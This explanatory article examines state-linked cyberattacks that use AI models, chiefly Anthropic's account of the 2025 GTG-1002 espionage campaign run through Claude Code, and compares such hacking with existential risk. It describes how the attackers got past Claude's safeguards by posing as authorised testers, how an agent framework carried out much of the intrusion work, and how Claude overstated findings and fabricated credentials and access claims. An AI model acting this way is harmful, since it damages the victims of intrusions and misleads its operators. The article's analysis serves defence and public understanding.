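# State-linked cyberattacks that use AI, and how they compare with existential risk

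## State-linked hacking, AI models and the two kinds of risk

State-linked hacking is unauthorised entry into computer systems by groups that a government runs, pays, directs or tolerates. These groups now use AI models, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants, to plan and speed up their work and sometimes to do parts of it. Recorded cases include a 2025 espionage campaign that attackers ran through Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the ARTEX attacks of 2026. Some researchers think this danger deserves more attention than the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or escape human control. Others think that ranking is a mistake. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how such hacking works, how investigators decide who did it, and what the fears of extinction and loss of control involve.

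### Who hacks for states, and why

In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep trying to break into American networks to collect intelligence, create options for future disruption and make money. In her testimony, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she gave a figure only for theft, saying that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for its weapons. Spies copy documents and messages and try to leave no trace, because a victim who notices will shut them out. Preparation for disruption can look much the same. Hackers enter a power company or telephone network, keep their access and leave it unused until a crisis, so an investigator who finds them may be unable to tell whether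 they came to spy or to prepare for disruption.

State-linked hackers vary widely in how close they are to the state. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) maps the groups that acted for Russia's side in the war on Ukraine. Government units such as Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, are the closest. Chatham House (2026), the London institute that published the paper, lists Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, Israel's Unit 8200 and North Korea's Bureau 121 as other examples of hackers who are legally part of a state. Contractors sell custom tools and break-ins to intelligence services for profit. Criminal gangs such as Conti and LockBit lock up victims' data for ransom. They spare Russian targets, the Russian authorities leave them alone, and their attacks sometimes serve Moscow's interests. Volunteer groups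 such as KillNet mostly knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They show little technical skill and get a lot of publicity from state media.

An older scheme, by the political scientist Tim Maurer, classifies state-linked hacking by what the government does. Weber (2018) describes its three categories in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a review of Maurer's book. A state may delegate work to hackers it effectively controls, orchestrate hackers who share its aims, giving them money and logistical help, or look away. The United States delegates through formal contracts with companies such as Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton. Iran has orchestrated students who used to act on their own. On Maurer's account, China moved from looking away in the 1990s to orchestration and then, under Xi Jinping, to delegation.

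None of these labels stays accurate for long, because groups rebrand, split and merge, and one gang may run a ransom scheme for itself and a political attack for somebody else. Hakmeh and colleagues add that public evidence often shows only that a group's actions fit a state's aims, not that the state ordered them. "State-linked" therefore covers anyone from soldiers to criminals whom the police ignore.

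### An intrusion from start to finish

Security analysts usually divide an intrusion into stages. This practice owes much to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin that the arms maker Lockheed Martin issued in 2010. The paper covers well-funded, trained attackers who pursue the same kind of secret for years, and it calls the sequence of steps in an intrusion a "kill chain". Attackers have to complete the whole chain, so a defender can stop them by breaking one link.

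In a hypothetical case, a government that sells gas is about to negotiate with a neighbouring country's energy ministry and wants to know the highest price the ministry will pay. It assigns a small team in its intelligence service to find out.

The team begins by reading the target ministry's website, staff profiles, conference programmes and purchasing notices to list the officials who work on gas and the software they probably use. This reading is slow for people, and much of it is in a foreign language, but a model can do most of it in minutes.

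The hackers then need a way into the ministry's systems. They can trick someone into opening a harmful file, or they can use code called an exploit to take advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the ministry's software. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An AI model can save them work either way, by drafting a plausible letter in the official's own language or by helping a programmer look for flaws and write code.

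An official in the gas department opens an attachment that seems to come from a colleague abroad. This starts the team's program on her laptop, where it restarts whenever the laptop does and receives commands from a server the team controls. Writing and repairing such programs is fairly ordinary software work, which coding models do well.

The laptop does not hold the price, though, so somebody has to work out how the ministry's network fits together, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until the team reaches the negotiators' files. Every network is different, so this stage takes up much of skilled people's time. They look at the results of each step, decide what they mean and choose the next one, perhaps hundreds of times. A model that answers questions can shorten each of those decisions, and if it makes the decisions itself, the specialist is free to attack another ministry.

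The team then steals copies of forty thousand documents, of which perhaps five matter. Somebody must sort and translate them, and a model may save more hours on this work than on any other part of the operation.

Even with this help, people still choose the target, pay for the servers, decide how much risk of discovery to accept and judge whether the price in the stolen memo is genuine. Uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other tools available, is a better measure of added harm than hours saved. An intelligence service with its own linguists and malware gains little from a fluent letter written by AI, while a volunteer group with neither might gain a lot.

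### Adviser, component, agent

The phrase "hackers used AI" can describe three different arrangements. In the simplest, a person uses the model as an adviser, asking it to translate a message, explain an error or write a piece of code, and then does the hacking themselves. The person sets the pace and still has to understand the victim's network.

Malware, or malicious software, can also use an AI model as a component. Once the program is running on the victim's machine, it sends a request to a model and uses the reply, for instance as new code. Its behaviour can then vary from one victim to the next without a programmer rewriting it. A weakness of this design is that the program must either reach a model over the internet or carry its own.

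An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. Attackers connect agents to hacking tools through an attack framework, which is software that hands out the steps of an intrusion and passes the results back. People may still pick the target and approve the riskier steps, so attacks vary in how autonomous they are. Agents also let attackers run more intrusions at once. A team of ten specialists can handle perhaps a handful, but attackers can keep adding agents for as long as they have money for computing.

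Each arrangement leaves different traces. The company that runs the model keeps records of an adviser's conversations, and its staff may find them. Investigators can take apart malware and see that it calls a model. An agent may leave records with the AI company and a trail of very rapid actions on the victim's network. But if the attackers use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the maker has no records.

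Official descriptions are often too vague to show which arrangement the attackers used. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. The October 2026 edition, summarised in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), adds techniques that rely on AI and an entry on an "AI-assisted" breach of Mexican government systems. Gabbard cited a data-extortion operation of August 2025 in which "cyber actors used an AI tool" against hospitals, emergency services and governments. It is unclear from either phrase how much of the work the AI did, and Gabbard did not tie her example to any state.

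### Deciding who did it

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who was behind an attack. "Who was behind it" can mean more than one thing, as Lin showed with an invented case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016). A US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a machine in Arkansas, whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. The man at the keyboard is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility, but they did not discuss hacking.

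One can attribute this attack to a machine, to the man who pressed the keys or to whoever bears ultimate responsibility. A technician who wants to stop the attack needs to identify the machine, a prosecutor needs to identify the man, and a government that wants to retaliate needs to identify the responsible party. Forensic evidence can't settle who is responsible, so somebody must decide whether a complaint over dinner makes Russia answerable. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) argues that policymakers should often start by asking who is to blame, and should hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory. This makes the problem easier, partly because it replaces the question of who carried out an attack with the question of which nation should answer for it.

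Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, described attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty. Investigators ask how the attackers got in, then what sort of operation it was, then who ran it and why. Certainty tends to fall along the way, since traces on a disk can settle how the attackers got in, while their motive is a hypothesis that has to be tested. For the wider questions, analysts combine many clues. *Six signals for threat attribution* groups these into the victim, the attackers' intent, their working methods, their tools, traces of identity and the servers they used.

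Any of these clues can mislead, and attackers sometimes plant them. According to an article on E-International Relations, when hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, the technical clues and the political motive first pointed to North Korea, but the FBI, which had its own intelligence, later attributed the attack to Russia with high confidence. AI probably makes attribution harder. Clumsy phrasing and coding habits have helped identify groups, but they are less useful as clues if a model writes both the messages and the code. However, an attacker who uses a company's model also leaves account records with that company, which victims would not have had.

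This is why the stated confidence matters as much as the name of the culprit. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for American intelligence analysts, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is: "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the sources behind a judgement and on how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst can have high confidence, for example, that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. To avoid confusing readers, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

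Security companies use similar language. Sophos reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little sign of deception, and warns that even these may be wrong. Chatham House reports that Google, Microsoft and the intelligence firm Recorded Future attach confidence levels to probable links between states and groups, and avoid claiming that a state commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. Governments, by contrast, gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of the public accusations that Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* examined. Legal responsibility is even harder to establish. Chatham House explains that, under the law of armed conflict, a state that finances or equips a hacker group is not responsible for it unless the state also instructs, directs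 or controls the group.

### How existential risk differs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The main existential worry about AI is loss of control, in which systems more capable than people pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Existential risk differs from state-linked hacking in four ways.

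State-linked hacking and loss of control over AI differ in intent. The people behind an intrusion want something, and other governments can threaten, bargain with or prosecute them. Humans could lose control of an AI system without anyone wanting that outcome, so there may be nobody to deter. The distinction is imperfect, because people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

**Size.** Shortly before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack put satellite modems out of action by the tens of thousands, in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In 2023 another temporarily shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecommunications provider. These attacks did real damage, but Hakmeh and colleagues point out that four years into the war the government still worked and the army still communicated. This was largely due to Ukraine's own defences and Western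 help, so a less prepared country might fare worse. Even so, the victims of a cyberattack can usually rebuild, whereas an existential catastrophe, by definition, allows no recovery.

State-linked hacking is already happening, while experts disagree about whether to expect the danger of an existential catastrophe within years, within decades or never.

State-linked hacking leaves victims, stolen money and malware that others can examine, while the case for existential risk rests on arguments, experiments with present-day models and expert judgement. In her testimony, Gabbard gave a dollar figure for North Korean theft. She also said that it would be "critical to ensure that humans remain in control" of AI, but did not estimate the chance that they will lose it. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence against existential risk, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. But it does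 mean that anyone comparing the two risks is comparing a count of past events with a forecast.

A severe attack on infrastructure, such as one that cuts off power and water across a large region for weeks in winter, falls between espionage and existential risk. As in espionage, somebody intends the harm, and there are smaller precedents: intruders struck Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and MITRE's latest catalogue covers attacks on American water utilities. But such an attack could kill far more people than the theft of a document, and the evidence for one on that scale, as for existential risk, is mostly forecasts. Society would probably recover, so the attack would not be existential unless it set off something worse, such as a war between nuclear powers. Much of the disagreement about how to rank the risks depends on whether people take AI-assisted hacking to mean this kind of attack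 or the theft of a negotiating position.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The public record is incomplete because many victims never disclose an attack and some never discover it. The available evidence comes from people with different vantage points, and what answers one question well often doesn't help with another.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' threat reports | What did attackers ask the company's own models to do? | The company cannot see open-weight models and may not know what happened to the victim |
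| Investigations of breached networks | What did the intruders do, and what did they take? | Investigators may have to infer AI's share of the work |
| Government advisories | Whom does a government blame, and what should defenders expect? | The supporting evidence is often secret |
| Controlled tests, some of them on cyber ranges (simulated networks) | What can a given model do under known conditions? | Real networks and their defenders differ from the test |
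| Risk estimates | How much harm might follow? | The results depend on assumptions about attackers and defenders |
| Surveys | Which danger do people rank higher? | Opinions do not measure the dangers themselves |

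## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a threat report describing how spies used Claude Code, a version of its AI model Claude that writes and runs software, to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack to run at such a scale with so little human intervention. Other security specialists began questioning the account the next day. Some of their doubts have since faded, but nearly all the public evidence still comes from Anthropic.

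### Targets, victims and the suspected culprit

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days its investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. As many as four succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), and in some of them the hackers stole sensitive information. Some press coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise careful, but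 it begins by saying, mistakenly, that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the Journal that the hackers had not succeeded against the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study Anthropic published in June, added that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as governments. American officials count banks and chemical plants as critical infrastructure, so the hackers may not have got into a power grid or a water system.

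Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It gave no level of confidence in its full report, but claimed "high confidence" in a shorter post with the same title. It did not explain its reasoning in either. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the reasons but said he could not disclose everything. The attackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

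Office hours are weak evidence, because millions of people keep them and a careful impostor could too. The overlap with known groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China. According to an analysis in SC Media, no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution at that point. Later descriptions were more cautious. MITRE's catalogue lists an actor with a "likely China nexus", and Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 of a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. None of these accounts makes clear whether the hackers were intelligence officers, contractors or freelancers.

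Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network company Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that Chinese spies who wanted to stay hidden could have used a private model instead of one whose maker watches for abuse. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Another possibility is that Claude was better at the work than any model they could run privately, and that they accepted the risk of losing some accounts.

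### Six phases, and where people decided

The attackers first built an attack framework that ran several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic described what followed in six phases.

Human operators started each attack by entering a target, which they chose with almost no help from Claude. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests.

Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, working on several organisations at once and keeping the information on each separate. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. The operators gave it little guidance during the survey. However, Klein told CyberScoop that Claude returned a list of its findings and did not test those systems until a person had reviewed the list.

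In the third phase, Claude looked for vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested code to exploit them. It reported the results to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example, this sequence took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on one system after another and recorded which gave access to what. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether to use them on particularly sensitive systems.

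Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by likely value to an intelligence service. In the invented case of the energy ministry, this would mean finding five useful documents among forty thousand. In one example, this phase took Claude two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reading its summary and approving what to take.

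Claude also kept notes throughout, which Anthropic counted as the sixth phase. The notes let operators resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but did not report what those teams did.

In its shorter post Anthropic estimated that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. Klein's description to the Journal suggests that they supervised the work itself as well as giving permission. He said that besides telling the model to continue or stop, an operator might respond, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" He told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", from the heading of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic,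 Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), fits this evidence well.

### What "80 to 90 per cent" counts

The best-known number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the company described that work in different ways. In the summary of the full report, it wrote that Claude carried out that share of "tactical operations". Later in the report, it wrote that Claude did that share of "all tactical work" while people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In the shorter post, it wrote that Claude performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". These quantities differ because tactical work consists of hands-on steps such as scanning a network, testing a password or copying a file, while a whole campaign also includes deciding whom to attack, preparing the attack and using the information obtained.

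Anthropic did not say what unit it had counted, such as requests, tasks or hours. It inferred the share from the pace of activity and the volume and patterns of requests. It also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, a sign that the model was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

Speed was central to Anthropic's argument that the model acted autonomously. Its post originally gave the peak rate as "thousands of requests per second", but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing each request, so it shows that software was driving Claude. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model", but a simple script can also send several requests a second. The pace does not show how many of the choices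 the model made and how many the attackers had already written into the framework, which by Anthropic's description managed the moves between phases.

The timings in the two examples don't match Anthropic's overall estimate either. The operators account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time, whether one compares the shortest times or the longest, while Anthropic credited people with 10 to 20 per cent overall. The estimate must therefore rest on something else or include other human work.

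Anthropic's figure for human effort seems to omit the most demanding human work. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. But the list of human responsibilities in Anthropic's report starts with launching a campaign, when the framework already existed. Anthropic also could not see what the operators did away from Claude, such as discussing targets with their superiors or reading the stolen documents. The figure is therefore probably too low for the operation as a whole.

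Even an exact count of steps would be a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose an intrusion takes a thousand steps, and 850 of them are attempts to use stolen passwords on one machine after another. A program that can do nothing else would have done 85 per cent of the steps, and a professional would still say that it had done the easy part. In this campaign Claude also did some work that normally takes skill, including writing exploit code and judging which records a spy would want, but the percentage does not show how much of its work was skilled and how much was routine.

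Klein also estimated that the same work would have required a team of about ten people. This estimate comes closer to measuring uplift, but it is one informed person's guess. Klein did not say how long the team would have needed, whether it would have had the usual automated tools, or whether he had allowed for the people who built the framework.

### False successes and ordinary tools

Claude made mistakes that mattered to its operators. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the model "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It produced passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told the Journal that Claude sometimes claimed access to an internal system it had not entered. Anthropic mentioned only occasional errors in its shorter post and gave no error rate in either document.

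These errors forced people to check the results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. How much this reduced the benefit of using AI depends on what they had to check. An operator can find out in seconds whether a password works, but may need to know an industry well to recognise that a supposedly secret design is already public. These were also the limits of 2025 models. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

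The attackers used very little malware of their own. They relied mainly on free, open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, such as scanners and password crackers, and put their own programming effort into connecting these to Claude. Anthropic concluded that attackers now gain more from combining common tools than from inventing new ones, so less experienced groups could soon run similar campaigns. Its critics found the use of common tools more reassuring, arguing that defenders already know how to detect them. Both could be true, because existing security systems can detect these tools, but many organizations don't have such systems, and an AI agent can try more targets.

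### What outsiders could not check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as server addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can look for in their records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist writing as "djnn", who listed other things that such reports normally include, among them the names of the tools and a description of what the attackers took. A month earlier, the American security company Volexity had published indicators with its report on a group that used AI and was believed to be linked to China. Anthropic did not answer reporters' requests for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

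Jen Easterly, former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but CyberScoop quotes her asking which tasks the AI had really sped up, where it had failed and how often people had stepped in.

Indicators could help a victim or a security company confirm an intrusion, but they would not have answered Easterly, because a scanner leaves much the same traces whether a person or a model starts it. To measure the AI's share of the work, someone outside Anthropic would have to read the records of what the attackers asked Claude to do and what it did. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish those records, since they probably contain victims' data and would help others repeat the attack. It could show them to a trusted outside reviewer, but its report doesn't mention such a review.

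Responding to the complaint about indicators, Klein said Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. If so, some defenders had the indicators they needed, but the public still had to trust the company's account. Anthropic did include indicators in its next big threat report, in September 2026, as Martin (2026) observed in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Those indicators concern other attackers and do not confirm what GTG-1002 did.

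Many later accounts of the campaign add no new evidence because they rely on Anthropic's own report. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* breaks the campaign down into more than twenty techniques, but it takes the details from that report and so is not independent confirmation. The House Committee on Homeland Security relied on the same report when it asked the company to testify. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing catastrophic risks, appeared as a witness in December 2025, according to the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further and treats the campaign as having "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", but it also cites Anthropic.

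### Was it new?

Some specialists accepted that the attacks had happened but thought them unremarkable. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many compared AI with Metasploit, a long-established toolkit of ready-made attack code. They considered such kits useful but did not think they had made hackers much more capable or their attacks more severe. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models should give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense.

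Tentler misreads the percentage, which was an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Anthropic had described plenty of nonsense in Claude's output, and most of the targets were not confirmed victims. An attacker can also tolerate failures that would make a model useless to a business, because an attacker loses little from a failed break-in and can move on to the next organisation.

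The comparison with Metasploit is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's later analysis partly supports it. Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with the other accounts in a set of 832 that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of attackers Anthropic rated medium-risk and fewer than several it rated low-risk. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because it had an agent link the techniques together, carry them out and choose what to do next. A toolkit like Metasploit supplies the techniques but leaves those choices to its user.

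The same study gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic designed the score and made the model's contribution one of its three components. A high score therefore partly restates the company's judgement that Claude did a great deal, and supports that judgement less than it seems to.

The idea of such a framework was not new. CyberScoop pointed out that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The 2025 campaign may have been the first time a state-linked group used such a framework successfully against real organisations.

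Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people working in the traditional way would have done better. SC Media suggested that the low success rate could mean either that the targets had good defences or that the AI had serious limits. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how often comparable groups succeed by hand against comparable targets. The number of victims may also matter more than the success rate. If the same operators could attack five organisations by hand and break into two, their success rate would be 40 per cent, three times as high as with Claude, but they would have half as many victims.

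Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, answered doubters at a security conference in March 2026 by saying that the attack worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). He based this on Anthropic's report, so his opinion is better evidence that experts find such an operation plausible than that it happened exactly as described.

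Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and other automated attacks followed, including ARTEX. These cases make it hard to maintain that an AI agent could not have done this kind of work. They do not show that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in September 2025, or that the people directing it served the Chinese state.

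### Whose interests the report served

Anthropic sells the product it was reporting on. Its report recommended AI for cyber defence and mentioned that the company's own investigators had relied heavily on Claude. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack, described the report as mostly showing off ("90% Flex 10% Value"). The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's then security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with very simple instructions. The security researcher Sean Heelan examined his example and concluded that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had been writing for non-experts.

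That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the report was also awkward for Anthropic, which had to admit that spies had deceived its model and used it to break into several organisations. It also volunteered that the model made things up. A company that cared only about its image might have banned the accounts and kept quiet. David Agranovich, who used to work on Russia at the US National Security Council and now works on security at Google, raised this problem when Anthropic published its next report in September 2026. Martin quotes him as saying that the public knew about the misuse only because the company had investigated it, and that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

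Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more political accusation. Replying to the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, he wrote that people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which an industry or part of it bends regulation to its own advantage, were manipulating the senator. LeCun thought that Anthropic was frightening everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". The worry has some logic, because a law that held developers responsible for misuse would hurt those with open-weight models more than Anthropic, which can monitor how people use Claude.

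Anthropic did not ask for such a law in the report. It recommended better defences, more sharing of information about threats and stronger safeguards across AI platforms. The attackers had also used a closed model, which makes the case awkward to cite in favour of closed models. Still, other people could easily use it to argue against open ones. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the attackers only because they used a platform where its staff were looking for abuse. That reasoning leads readily to distrust of any model that nobody monitors.

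LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta had released open-weight models. Neither side's interests are evidence of whether Claude helped hackers break into four organisations. In the remarks The Stack quotes, LeCun did not dispute any specific finding. One can accept Anthropic's account of the attacks and still think restricting open models would be a bad response.

### What one such report can establish

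If Anthropic interpreted its records honestly and confirmed the break-ins properly, this one case is enough to show that an AI agent available in 2025 could do much of the hands-on work of an intrusion under human supervision. That would hold even if the attackers were not Chinese or the model did only 60 per cent of the work.

The case can't show how common such attacks were. Anthropic published it because it was exceptional, and the company's wider data suggest that it was. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues used Claude to move between systems inside a victim's network. But those data cover only people who used Claude and got caught, so they leave out any group that ran a private model instead, as Saade thought a Chinese intelligence service would.

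Anthropic's report also cannot show how much Claude helped the attackers, because it does not say how GTG-1002 performed before adopting Claude or how a similar group without AI fared against similar targets. An investigator with access to both the records of Claude's activity and a victim's records could at least establish which of the model's reported successes were real and what the attackers did without Claude.

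## What AI companies report about other state-linked users

GTG-1002 was one group on one company's platform, but Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published threat reports about many other state-linked users since February 2024. At first the companies described hackers who asked models for translations and simple code, but by 2026 they were describing some who let models carry out much of an intrusion. These reports are good evidence of what some groups can do with AI, but they don't reliably show how many groups do it.

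### How a company finds hackers among its users

A single request to an AI model rarely reveals that the user is a hacker. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters asked Gemini, Google's AI model, about job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. A real recruiter might ask the same questions. Investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, as the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes.

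AI companies can detect state-linked users when automated systems flag requests for harmful tools or when hackers make mistakes that reveal who they are. Google acted on both kinds of clue in the cases it published in February. Companies can also learn of misuse from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

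The best evidence comes from matching a conversation with an AI model to an attack. A group that Google calls UNC6418, and has not attributed to any state, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Google is unusually well placed to make such matches because it runs an email service and employs investigators who help the victims of intrusions.

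When a company concludes that it has found a hacker, it closes the hacker's accounts and often warns the authorities and other companies. It also uses the case to improve its automated detection, which makes it more likely to find other hackers.

### What OpenAI found

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down the accounts of five state-linked groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) presented the research behind the announcement. The groups had used OpenAI's models to search public information, translate, find mistakes in code and do basic programming, according to OpenAI's summary in Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024). One of them, Forest Blizzard, which is backed by the Russian military, had researched satellite and radar technologies that might matter in the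 war in Ukraine. In all these cases, the models assisted people who carried out the operations themselves. Models of that time could not do much more, so this limited use does not show that the hackers were being cautious.

OpenAI's findings had changed little by October 2025. Hackers were adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new methods around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Russian-language groups, for example, tried to improve programs that steal passwords or control a victim's computer remotely. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities.

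A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had discovered GTG-1002 using Claude to run intrusions. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because the group relied on ordinary tools and OpenAI was describing only its own models. But OpenAI's report doesn't cover state-linked hacking in general, and it omits the most important case of the year.

In 2026, OpenAI's reports mostly concerned misuse other than hacking. The contents page of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, lists scams, one case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. One of the four is misleadingly named "Cyber Special Operations". In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about data centres and electricity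 prices. The October report covered Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). None of this is evidence about intrusions, although a headline about "state-linked misuse of AI" could cover both. It's unclear whether state hackers had moved to other models, had become harder to catch or were absent from the cases OpenAI chose to publish.

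### What Google found

Google names the groups it tracks in two main ways. Names that start with APT, for "advanced persistent threat", belong to groups its analysts know well. Names that start with UNC belong to clusters of activity they have not yet categorised.

In the February report's clearest example of planning an attack, the Chinese group APT31 asked Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and draw up plans for testing specific organisations in the United States. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled APT31's accounts and did not report that any intrusion followed, so the case is evidence of preparation only.

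Other groups used Gemini for narrower tasks. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, supplied a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to engage. UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week for help with its code, but Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules. Google concluded that no state-linked group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* reports that no state group had used Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, as GTG-1002 had with Claude. The article describes UNC795 as North Korean, apparently by mistake.

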